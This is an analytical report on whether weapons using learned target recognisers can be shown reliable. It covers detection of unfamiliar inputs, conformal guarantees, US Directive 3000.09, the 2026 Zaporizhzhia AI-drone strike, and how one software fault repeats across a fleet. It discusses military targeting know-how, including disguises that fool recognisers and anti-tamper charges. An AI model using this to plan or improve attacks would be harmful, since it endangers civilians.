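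A narrow envelope is nevertheless the most convincing of the engineering replies, because it limits the weapon to conditions close to those tested instead of relying on the network to handle different ones. It also sacrifices the most military value, because much of the appeal of a learned recogniser is that it can find hidden vehicles in cluttered places, where the envelope is hardest to define.

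### Simulated trials

A simulator can run 7.2 million trials at little expense, and it can place a harvester in a snowstorm without the need for real snow. This makes it very good at finding failures. If a network attacks a simulated bus in fog, its developers have found a failure, even if the fog is not quite realistic.

Simulation is much weaker evidence that failures are absent. Thirty thousand error-free simulated trials support an error rate below 1 in 10,000 for images from the simulator. To apply this figure to real images, we would need to know how much the network's behaviour differs between simulated and real images, which is again the problem of unlike distributions. A simulator also contains only what its programmers put into it.

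Recognisers trained on simulated images can work well on real ones. In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (2021), Inkawhich and colleagues trained radar recognisers entirely on computed images of military vehicles and tested them on real ones. Standard training gave poor accuracy, but changes to the images and the networks raised it above 95 per cent. They could measure this improvement because they had real, labelled images of the same vehicles. An army preparing for a war in a place it has never filmed doesn't have such images to test against.

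### Detecting the unfamiliar and holding fire

If nobody can foresee every condition, the weapon might at least detect unfamiliar ones and hold fire. Some detectors check whether the recogniser's highest confidence score is low. Others take the numbers that summarise the image in the network's inner layers and measure how far they are from those of the training images. If the distance exceeds a set limit, the weapon does not attack.

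Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when a training method can be sure to find a good detector. They combined two errors into one:

R(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

Here R_in is the error of detector h on familiar images, R_out is its error on unfamiliar ones, and α is the share of images that are unfamiliar when the detector is in use. The detector learns only from familiar images. The problem is learnable, in the paper's sense, if, with enough training images, some method can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible R for every kind of unfamiliar image under consideration.

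Fang, Li and colleagues proved that this requires a single detector that can do as well on familiar and unfamiliar images together as the best detector for each could do alone. When the two kinds overlap, this generally fails, because one picture would then need two different answers, as with the abandoned army trucks. They also proved that, even without overlap, the problem is unlearnable in some settings if the unfamiliar images can be almost anything. With no overlap and suitable limits on the possible images, however, detection is learnable. The theorems therefore show that a detector's success depends on assumptions about the unfamiliar images that the training data cannot confirm, but not that a particular detector will fail.

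In 2025, Li, Lu, Kirichenko and colleagues made a more practical criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A low confidence score means that the network is unsure which label to choose, and a large distance means that its internal values are unusual, but neither establishes that the object is of a new kind. The harvester with its unloading pipe extended, for example, was new to the network but could still score 0.98 for "tank". Li and colleagues found that larger models, more data and training with examples of odd images did not remove the problem.

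A detector that catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar objects may catch a much smaller share of those that the recogniser mistakes for targets. If the detector is built on the same network as the recogniser, the objects it is most likely to class as familiar are also those that most resemble targets to the network. Suppose a drone passes 1,000 farm machines of kinds that its training images lacked, and the recogniser would take 100 of them for tanks. If the detector caught 95 of those 100, 5 wrongful attacks would remain. If it caught only 60, 40 would remain, although its overall rate could still be close to 95 per cent.

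Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, concludes that neither operators nor current systems can be relied on to spot such errors consistently in real time. That is a fair conclusion from this evidence, though a detector that catches some errors is still worth fitting. The detector will also stop the weapon from attacking some real targets, and an enemy can cause this deliberately by making its tanks look unusual. If drones keep returning without attacking, their commander has a reason to relax the limit that stops them.

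### Guarantees from calibration

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, turns a network's scores into decisions with a mathematically guaranteed limit on the error rate, however poor the network is. In one version for the tank-hunting drone, engineers run the recogniser on 999 civilian vehicles and sort the scores for "tank". They set the tenth-highest score as the threshold, and the drone attacks only above it. If a new civilian vehicle comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top ten, so the chance that the drone wrongly attacks the vehicle is at most 1 per cent.

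This condition, called exchangeability, requires that the order in which the 1,000 vehicles appear carry no information, so that the new vehicle could equally have been any of the others. A vehicle seen in snow after 999 seen in summer violates the condition. If snow raises the scores of civilian vehicles, far more than 1 per cent may pass, and the procedure will not detect this.

Some methods relax the condition. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that gives more weight to calibration images that resemble those in the field. Engineers must know how much more or less common each kind of image is in the field than in the calibration set, and the correct label for a given image must be the same in both. The method cannot correct for snow if the calibration set contains no images of it. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*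 (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) shows that the guarantee weakens by no more than a measure of the difference between the calibration data and the new data. When the two are very different, little or nothing of the guarantee remains.

Even where the guarantee holds, it can be weaker than it seems. It limits wrongful attacks to 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, the same false-positive rate that made about ten out of eleven alarms false over the town. A guarantee of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration vehicles. This is fewer than the 30,000 clean trials because the guarantee is an average over the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. With the set they did draw, the rate of wrongful attacks may be higher.

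### Monitoring and updates

Once the weapon is in service, its users can collect the data that testing lacked. They can compare incoming images with the training images, check strikes afterwards and withdraw the weapon if errors rise. Such monitoring detects changes that nobody foresaw, but only after the weapon has encountered them. A one-way drone destroys itself and often its target, and without a radio it sends back no images. If investigators can establish the facts in one wrongful strike out of five, the first one they confirm will, on average, be the fifth.

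In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, and that six had identified risks in operational use. The ten projects include surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons, and some are at an early stage, so the survey is weak evidence about any particular weapon. It does show that monitoring, which the Pentagon's own guidelines encourage, is not yet routine.

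When monitoring reveals a fault, the usual remedy is to retrain the network on new images. The earlier tests then no longer show whether the network is reliable, because the 30,000 clean trials were run with the old constants. Two networks trained on the same data with different seeds can behave differently in new conditions, so a network retrained on new data can too, and it may lose an ability that nobody was trying to change. Even rounding the constants so that the network fits a cheaper chip alters it slightly. Browne and Bailey likewise argue that a system that was ready at deployment can become unready after retraining, or as conditions drift.

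Engineers can rerun all their recorded trials on the new version overnight. This finds many faults, but only in situations they have already recorded. The recordings also become less useful with repeated use, because developers who keep adjusting a network until it passes the same test gradually fit it to that test. Ukrainian developers retrain their modules between missions, which leaves little time to film anything new. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, with a document listing the training data and known failure modes. That would help buyers choose, but the certificate would cover the version for sale, and a drone at the front may run a much later one.

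### What the United States requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires developers to verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works as expected.

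Other rules limit the damage when a weapon fails. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or wait for an operator's input before continuing, and a drone without a radio can only break off. The design must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. After a change to a weapon that has passed its operational tests, engineers must run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that the change has not damaged critical safety features.

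The directive sets no permitted error rate, number of trials or level of confidence, since a gun that shoots at missiles over the sea and a drone that hunts vehicles near villages need different standards. But this means an office could call 300 failure-free trials sufficient without contradicting the directive.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before development and again before fielding. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, available in an unofficial copy from AGORA, requires a new review when algorithms, operating environments or target sets change substantially beyond what the officials approved. This takes account of the problem with updates, but someone must first decide that a change is substantial, and retraining can change a network's behaviour without changing its purpose. According to Breaking Defense, either review can be waived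 for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to limit these waivers and noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA.

Semi-autonomous weapons are subject to the testing rules but generally do not need the senior review. If a "specific target group" can mean any tanks in a wide area, a weapon whose network picks out each tank could count as semi-autonomous and avoid the review. Just Security notes that the directive's examples, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, suggest a narrower meaning but do not make clear how narrow.

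On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks to US troops, including friendly fire. The update was still pending in late July. Neither KJZZ's account of the October audit nor MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, also from October, mentions a new version. That is only weak evidence that none had appeared, but the January 2023 text remains the latest one whose contents are publicly established.

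Other Pentagon decisions favour speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a 28 September memorandum on defences against drones. The memorandum bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. It also requires approvers to use test results from other services to speed up approval for commanders facing the same threat. This makes sense for a sensor that tracks drones against the sky, because it works in much the same way everywhere. It would be riskier for a system that recognises objects on the ground, where the surroundings differ even when the threat is the same.

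MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon plans to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which autonomous weapons systems to expand. Combat provides realistic conditions that a test range lacks, but evaluating weapons there means that some of the trials take place among people who are not part of any test. A wrongful strike will enter the record only if someone finds out what the weapon hit.

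## Which misidentifications have been documented?

No public account appears to establish that a learned autonomous weapon misidentified its target in any strike. An investigator would have to show that software chose the object without a person, what kinds of target it was meant to attack, and that it misclassified the object. In the best-documented case, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Software probably chose the target, but it may well have recognised that target correctly. The clearest recorded errors come from trials of recognition software that was not steering a weapon.

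### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a small fixed-wing drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front line. It hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run from the drone, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. An early prm.ua report, *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*, listed two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy.

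Seven weeks later, on 24 August, the New York Times published an investigation which concluded that experimental AI had guided the drone entirely. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, identifies the drone as a Molniya. The ordinary Molniya is a cheap plywood aircraft that an operator steers by radio. The experts think operators programmed the AI version to fly to the petrol station, where its software searched for a kind of object it had been trained to recognise, probably propane tanks.

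The experts had several grounds for calling the drone autonomous, and some prove more than others.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna, and no radio signals from any of the roughly six drones in the group | No operator steered the drone by radio | The drone may have followed a stored route to a stored position |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars | The drone could run a trained recogniser | The same hardware can navigate, or hold a lock on a target that a person chose |
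| Images of the terrain stored on the computer | The drone could find its way by camera | Navigation does not require choosing a target |
| Code that, according to the experts, showed which kinds of object the software was trained to attack | The software could choose a target by itself | What the software detected on this flight, and with what score |

The case therefore rests mainly on the code, which the experts could read because the computer was not encrypted.

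It is less certain which drone the code came from. According to Meduza, officials said the readable computer was in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but several such drones had struck the city. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) mentions computers in the wreckage of other drones. The newspaper's reporters saw two AI-equipped drones that had failed to explode and photographed the Nvidia module in each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were its own, but this does not establish what software ran on them. The published article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

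Ukrainian specialists had not always taken the hardware alone as proof of autonomy. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had described a Molniya with a camera, a computer and no control antenna, but said only that its target search and attack might become fully autonomous in the near future. Three days before the strike, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) reported that he had since announced large-scale use of an autonomous Molniya.

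Some of this caution disappeared as the story spread. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that the strike would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind if the findings held up. The Insider reports her judgement without that condition. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the strike "one of the first confirmed cases" of its kind and states that the drone struck the petrol station. The OECD labels this summary AI-generated. The entry relies on the same investigation, so it is not independent evidence of the strike.

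The fatal drone probably chose its final target. It flew without radio signals in a group of similar drones, and investigators had already found the same combination of camera, computer and missing antenna in other wrecks. But this conclusion about one drone is inferred from its type, and it depends on experts from a country at war with the drone's owner.

### Instruction, recognition and navigation

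Even if software chose the target, misidentification is only one possible cause of the deaths. The people who programmed the drone may instead have given it a wrongful target, or the drone may have recognised the right object but failed to reach it.

There is good evidence that Russian forces meant to hit petrol stations. In Komersant Ukrainian's *Over the past month, the Russians have attacked about 100 Ukrainian gas stations*, published on the day of the strike, a fuel company's marketing director said that about 100 stations had been attacked in a month. He said the attacks used Shahed-type drones and Lancets, so the campaign did not depend on the AI Molniya. Vitaliy Kim, head of the Mykolaiv region, described the attacks there as a "response" to Ukrainian strikes on Russian fuel facilities, according to Korabelov.info's *Russian "Molniya" drones attack gas stations*. Local services in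 Zaporizhzhia also listed petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks among the targets of the autonomous drones.

If the drone dived at a propane tank, its recogniser did what its developers had trained it to do. A more accurate recogniser would have found the tank more reliably and made the attack more likely to succeed. People are responsible for choosing a petrol station as the destination and propane tanks as the target profile.

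The accounts also agree that the drone did not reach the tanks. The Insider reports that it failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* says it hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. On this evidence, the drone exploded where it did because its navigation failed. A pilot watching the video might have steered around the building, but piloted drones also hit walls, and a pilot who reached the tanks could have killed more people.

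The software could have misidentified something on or beside the building as a propane tank, causing the drone to dive at it. The wreckage would look much the same either way. The code shows what kinds of object the drone was meant to detect. To find out what it detected in its last seconds, investigators would need the camera frames, labels and scores from that flight, and no account mentions anyone recovering them.

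The strike is therefore limited evidence that learned weapons are too unpredictable to use. It is much clearer evidence that sending such a weapon into a city after a target surrounded by civilians is dangerous, and would be even if the weapon recognised targets perfectly.

### Hiding from the recogniser

Rzeczpospolita, drawing on the New York Times, reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have begun to set plastic sheets at unusual angles around propane tanks to make the tanks harder for software to identify. No other account found so far independently confirms this. Ukrainian News' *Gas stations near front lines in Zaporizhzhia Region will be protected* reports that the authorities have a standard design for protective structures at petrol stations, and that they say such structures worked during an attack on one station in the city. A physical barrier can stop a drone whether a person or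 a program is steering it, so its success doesn't show whether the sheets work.

The sheets could plausibly work because the drone's training images probably showed few tanks behind tilted plastic. Russian forces have tried something similar on their trucks. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) describes striped paint meant to confuse recognition software and quotes the engineer Todd Humphreys, who points out that zebra-striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data. These disguises show that people on both sides believe the software can be fooled, but neither source compares how often drones hit disguised and undisguised objects, so the software's true error rate is unknown.

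A disguise that works makes the drone miss a tank, which is a false negative. The outcome for residents then depends on what the software does when it finds no target. A one-way drone may crash, dive at a stored position, or keep searching until another object passes the threshold. If it keeps searching, covering the tanks at one station could send it to another place, or to something that only resembles a tank.

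### Other attacks attributed to autonomous weapons

The V2U, the Russian drone in which Ukrainian technicians found no components for operator control, has also harmed civilians. CSIS concludes that Russia has kept developing its use of the drone "despite resulting civilian casualties", but those casualties do not in themselves show that the recogniser made mistakes. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov says that Russian troops used V2Us to attack petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, which again suggests that people chose that kind of target.

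Beskrestnov also explains that an operator can tell such a drone to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it detects, and can supply an example of what a warehouse looks like. A drone that follows this order correctly might destroy a store of ammunition or grain. An observer who later sees a burnt grain store cannot tell whether the software misidentified it as a military building or correctly identified it as a warehouse.

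A weapon cannot misidentify a target if its target profile includes every kind of object. This was true of the ten quadcopters near Bakhmut if, as their manufacturer says, they had instructions to destroy everything they encountered.

Ukraine has tested its own target-selecting systems against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea. According to Rzeczpospolita, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said no civilians died in these tests. His government had limited ability to check this because it did not control the territory, and the Russian authorities there would have their own motives in deciding what to disclose.

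An older case from Libya became a famous precedent because of an ambiguous sentence. In its March 2021 report, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya described how government-aligned forces pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar in 2020. It wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and engaged those troops and their convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel added that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

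The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 or establish that the drone had used its autonomous mode in any particular attack, although many news reports treated the case as the first time an autonomous weapon had killed someone. The panel's use of "or" means that remotely piloted aircraft may have carried out the strikes. STM, the manufacturer, later said that the Kargu-2 needs an operator to approve an attack. Even if the drone did select its own targets, the panel reported no misidentification, so the case cannot show how often such a weapon makes mistakes.

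Errors that journalists attribute to Lavender, the Israeli system that ranks people for possible attack, raise a separate problem, because people approved those strikes.

### Errors in military trials

Testers can confirm misidentifications in trials because they know what each object really is. The best-known example is a US Air Force experiment that Defense One reported in December 2021. Major General Daniel Simpson described a program that searched for a surface-to-surface missile in images taken at an oblique angle. When it was given images of several missiles taken by another sensor from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence in its answers was about 90 per cent.

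High confidence combined with low accuracy makes a confidence threshold unsafe. If the 90 per cent was the program's average score, at least half of its answers must have scored 0.80 or more, because no score can exceed 1. Three-quarters of all its answers were wrong. Even if every answer below 0.80 was wrong, at least a quarter of all answers were wrong and would still have passed a threshold of 0.80. A weapon that relied on this score would often have attacked the wrong thing.

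Simpson blamed the training data, and the failure fits what the radar studies found when viewing angles changed. But he was a general summarizing an early experiment, and he did not give the number of images or the scoring details that outside researchers would need to repeat the test.

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme whose software marks possible military objects in drone and satellite images for human analysts. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that personnel of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven identified one correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow.

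One would expect a drop this large in snow from a recogniser trained on few snowy images. The figures do not separate missed tanks from other objects that the software called tanks, though only the second kind of error would cause a wrongful attack. They also include no human score for snow, and people too find snow-covered tanks harder to see. The Air Force result and the Maven figures both come from older software. They show that military recognisers have failed badly in changed conditions, but they cannot be used as error rates for the systems of 2026.

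### What results from the front measure

Recent results from Ukraine are mostly about hits. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times. Without the number of launches, this does not show that the guidance has become more reliable, because launching ten times as many guided drones at the same success rate would produce the same increase.

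In tests that month, each drone had to detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, lock on to it and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. This is a demanding test of tracking, but to measure misidentification the ministry would also have to put buses and farm vehicles on the range and count how often the drones locked on to them. The ministry says that a person decides when to use the technology. That gives it less reason to run such a test, and makes the results of the tests it did run a poor guide to drones that select targets alone.

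The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law claims that its TFL-1 module, which adds target lock to another maker's drone for as little as $150, multiplies hit rates by two to five. The gain is plausible because jamming brings down many radio-controlled drones before they arrive, and the module can finish the attack without a signal. A higher hit rate therefore need not mean better recognition. The pilot chooses the target, and if the pilot mistakes an ambulance for an army vehicle, the module helps the drone hit the ambulance.

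Analysts in Ukraine expect systems with more autonomy to make errors. One specialist told UNN in *Without GPS and constant communication* that a drone flying 200 km on its own could malfunction on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians. This was an informed prediction rather than an account of an actual incident.

### Why the absence of cases proves little

There appears to be no publicly known case of a learned autonomous weapon repeating a misidentification. Proving one would take at least two documented errors by copies of the same software, and so far not even one has been adequately documented. This offers little reassurance, because most errors probably do not become public.

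The weapon normally destroys the evidence when it explodes, and if it fails to explode, it may still do so later. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Beskrestnov found a separate circuit in an intercepted AI Molniya that sets off a charge when someone opens the top cover. Investigators who get past that circuit still need to read the drone's computer, which Russia could easily encrypt, as Ukrainian firms already do with theirs.

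Independent observers have seen very few wrecks. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Beskrestnov says that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month, apparently counting all versions. That figure is hard to reconcile with Euromaidan Press's report of up to 10 Russian launches a day towards Zaporizhzhia. Even if the true total is far lower, the two AI-equipped wrecks that New York Times reporters saw are a tiny sample, and both came from drones that had malfunctioned.

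The attacker may not know what happened either, since a drone without a radio sends nothing back. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, believes the Russians are using these attacks to find errors and correct them. To do so, they would have to learn the results another way, such as from a reconnaissance drone or Ukrainian news reports.

Video of a strike can help but is seldom conclusive. CSIS examined reports that an upgraded Lancet had struck a fast-moving Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian technical specialists who assessed the footage thought the Lancet's manoeuvres in its final approach looked more like a human operator's than an onboard program's. External footage would be even weaker evidence of how recognition software had labelled the target than of who was steering.

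Investigators had much more success after US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts that the governments involved could examine how the system had classified the aircraft because they were allies. Russia and Ukraine do not cooperate in this way.

The lack of publicly proven cases is only weak evidence that learned weapons have not attacked the wrong kind of object. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that they had made this error 20 times, and that each error had a 2 per cent chance of coming to light with enough evidence to prove it. The chance that none of the 20 would be publicly proven is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent.

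The absence of documented cases is still some evidence that autonomous Molniyas do not regularly dive at objects that look nothing like their targets. Ukraine has a strong interest in publicising Russian drones that go astray, and its specialists inspect as much wreckage as they can. Residents and soldiers would probably notice such a pattern even without access to the code. They would be much less likely to notice a drone that mistook a civilian lorry for a military one, since Russian drones with human pilots also attack civilian vehicles.

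## How does one mistake become many, and can a human supervisor stop it?

Suppose an army launches 1,000 munitions and each has a 1 per cent chance of striking the wrong kind of object. If the errors are independent, caused by a scratched lens on one munition and a loose cable in another, about 10 strikes go wrong, and the chance of more than 20 is about 0.15 per cent. Now suppose instead that all the munitions share a fault that makes every one of them err under certain conditions, and that the chance of meeting those conditions is 1 per cent. The expected number of mistaken strikes is still 10, but there is a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000.

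When many copies of a system fail together because they share a fault, engineers call it common-cause failure. Copies of a learned recogniser have the same constants, so they give the same scores to the same image. Ordinary software can fail this way too. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016, Center for a New American Security) recounts that eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not revealed how the software would react to the crossing.

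A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when the weapons in a fleet share a fault. The fleet in the example has a 61 per cent chance of completing 50 campaigns without a wrongful strike. Successful test launches can also be weak evidence if they all take place in the same weather.

Real fleets fall between the two extremes. If shared faults account for a tenth of each munition's 1 per cent risk and independent faults for the rest, the expected number of wrongful strikes is still about 10, and the chance that all 1,000 go wrong is 0.1 per cent. Nobody seems to have published the actual split between shared and independent faults for a learned weapon. The split would also vary with the battlefield, because munitions that share a weakness in snow fail together only if they are all flying over snow.

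An army could spread the risk by using four different recognisers, each in 250 munitions. If each recogniser had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a campaign and their faults were independent, at least one would fail in about 4 per cent of campaigns, but all four would fail together in only one in 100 million. But the faults are unlikely to be independent, because developers would probably train all four on the same scarce images. Li, Yang and colleagues examined eight radar networks and found that all of them relied to some degree on the ground around the vehicle. The army would also have to test each recogniser separately.

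### How delay adds to the damage

Once a shared fault is making every launch end in a wrongful strike, the damage depends on how long the launches continue:

wrongful strikes = launches per hour × hours until the launches stop

Suppose an army launches 20 drones an hour. The first searches for an hour, then dives and hits a bus. The news takes two hours to reach the unit, and the commander needs another hour to believe the report and halt the launches. By then the army has launched 80 drones. If the news had arrived in ten minutes, it would have launched about 43. If the army had launched 1,000 drones within ten minutes, no report could have arrived in time to stop the launches. Only a radio order telling the drones in the air to break off could have limited the damage.

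People can be slow to find a fault even with instruments in front of them. Scharre describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. A repair tag hid the first valve's indicator light, and the second valve's light had failed. Users of a one-way drone without a radio have no instruments to check and depend on any news that comes from the place it hit.

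Scharre's case against removing people from attack decisions rests on the time between a failure and its correction. He calls the harm a malfunctioning weapon can do in that time its "damage potential". This increases with the power of the warhead, the speed of the attacks, the ammunition on board, the area the weapon can reach and the time before anyone intervenes. Because a software flaw is likely to be present in every copy of the weapon, he argues, an army must add up the damage potential of all the copies operating at once.

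To show the effect of autonomy alone, he compares four weapons that hunt radars, two real and two hypothetical. He supposes that all four have the same fault, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Time in the air | Human approval | Wrongful strikes before a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | About 4.5 minutes | An operator launches it at a known or likely radar | One per launch |
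| Harpy, a loitering munition | More than 2.5 hours | None after launch | One per munition, including those already in the air |
| Reusable drone that asks for approval (hypothetical) | Long enough to search a wide area | A remote controller approves each target | One per approval |
| Reusable autonomous drone (hypothetical) | Possibly 8 to 24 hours | None after launch | As many as its missiles allow |

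Scharre assumes that autonomous weapons work properly in most conditions, and allows that they may fail less often than weapons under human control. He argues that their rare failures can still be much worse. He adds that differences between people protect against mass failure, because thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

The argument is weaker for the one-way drones in Ukraine than for a drone that carries many missiles. A one-way drone can make only one wrongful strike, so an army can limit the damage by stopping launches. Euromaidan Press puts the maximum number of AI Molniyas launched towards Zaporizhzhia at ten a day, so a fault that went unnoticed for a week would affect at most 70 drones. Soldiers also share mistakes more often than Scharre's comparison suggests, since one false intelligence report can send many crews to the wrong place. But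 some of those crews may notice on arrival that they are looking at a school, whereas copies of the same recogniser are all prone to the same error.

### Hypothetical cases of repeated error

There is no well-documented case of a learned weapon repeating a misidentification, so writers on the subject have invented hypothetical ones. Scharre imagines a Patriot air-defence battery that nobody can observe or halt. Real Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, in one case after the system mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radar missile. Scharre thinks an autonomous version could well have repeated this error. His scenario assumes that similar aircraft keep flying within range and that nothing else interrupts the battery. It has a firmer basis than most such scenarios because the first error really happened, although the Patriot used programmed rules, not a learned recogniser.

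In *Known Unknowns*, a widely cited report published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) argues that some failures are inevitable because wartime data differ from development data, even though nobody can anticipate what those failures will be. In comments for Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, he described a hypothetical reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians, because of bad data or enemy deception. Soldiers then act on the rating without knowing that it is wrong.

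A single false rating could affect every strike in the area, even if the weapons recognised their targets perfectly. This assumes that the soldiers have no better information, or no time to consult it. The article's journalist adds another hypothetical, in which an infrared sensor mistakes the heat of several radiators for people. That error would repeat only if many buildings had similar radiators and many weapons used the same recogniser, and the article specifies neither.

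In UNIDIR's press release (2021), Holland Michel called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Scharre, more carefully, considers it a misunderstanding to call complex autonomous systems simply unpredictable, because they may behave predictably in most conditions while their users remain unsure where those conditions end. His view fits the evidence on recognisers better, since engineers can measure error rates well in conditions they can sample.

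Scherer (2016) gives another hypothetical in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute. An American general deploys 50 autonomous weapons for urban combat in the Persian Gulf region. One of them mistakes a house for a sniper's nest and attacks it, killing ten civilians. It had learned from an earlier war in the Caucasus that snipers favoured houses with similar features. Soldiers who knew the street would have realised that glare from a nearby glass building made the house a poor position for a sniper.

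Scherer assumes that the weapon learns during operations and keeps what it has learned from one war to the next, which no weapon now in use is publicly known to do. The story also contains only one error. Each weapon has learned from its own battles, so the other 49 might not repeat the mistake. If the army had pooled their experience in one network, all 50 might attack such houses. Separate learning would confine the fault to one weapon, but it would also make the officers' experience with other units a poor guide to this one, even though they had given similar orders before without incident.

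### One correction for the whole fleet

Shared software also makes it possible to remove a fault from every copy. After 80 wrongful strikes, an update could in principle correct the remaining 920 munitions overnight. To correct a bad habit among its soldiers, an army has to train each of them, and some will forget. Scharre briefly acknowledges that people could correct even a fully autonomous weapon between missions.

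A civilian failure shows how quickly software can spread both a fault and its remedy. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand.

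A misidentification usually takes longer to correct, because engineers may have no earlier version without the fault to restore. They have to find out what the weapon hit and why before they can retrain and retest the network. They then have to update drones that may be in crates near the front. Until the new version is ready, commanders can forbid launches in the conditions that seem to cause the error, such as snow. Updates can make a fleet safer over the years, and perhaps safer than soldiers, but they cannot prevent the wrongful strikes that occur before anyone identifies the fault.

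### What a supervisor can see, and for how long

A person watching the weapon could shorten that delay from hours to seconds. A weapon with a "human in the loop" needs a person's approval before each attack, so it is not autonomous under the ICRC's definition. One with a "human on the loop" attacks unless someone stops it.

A few seconds can be enough for a human supervisor to stop a mistake. Scharre recounts that in April 1999 the crew of a US F-15E fired a missile at a suspected radar in Serbia and steered it using the picture from its infrared camera. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer announced a diversion into an empty field. The officer had about nine seconds to act, only one missile to watch, and a picture that made the mistake obvious.

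Someone supervising drones may have more time but less attention for each one. CSIS gives 1 km as the average distance at which Ukrainian modules recognise a target in combat. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers that distance in 36 seconds. If one person supervises 20 such drones and they all find targets at once, the supervisor has less than two seconds for each.

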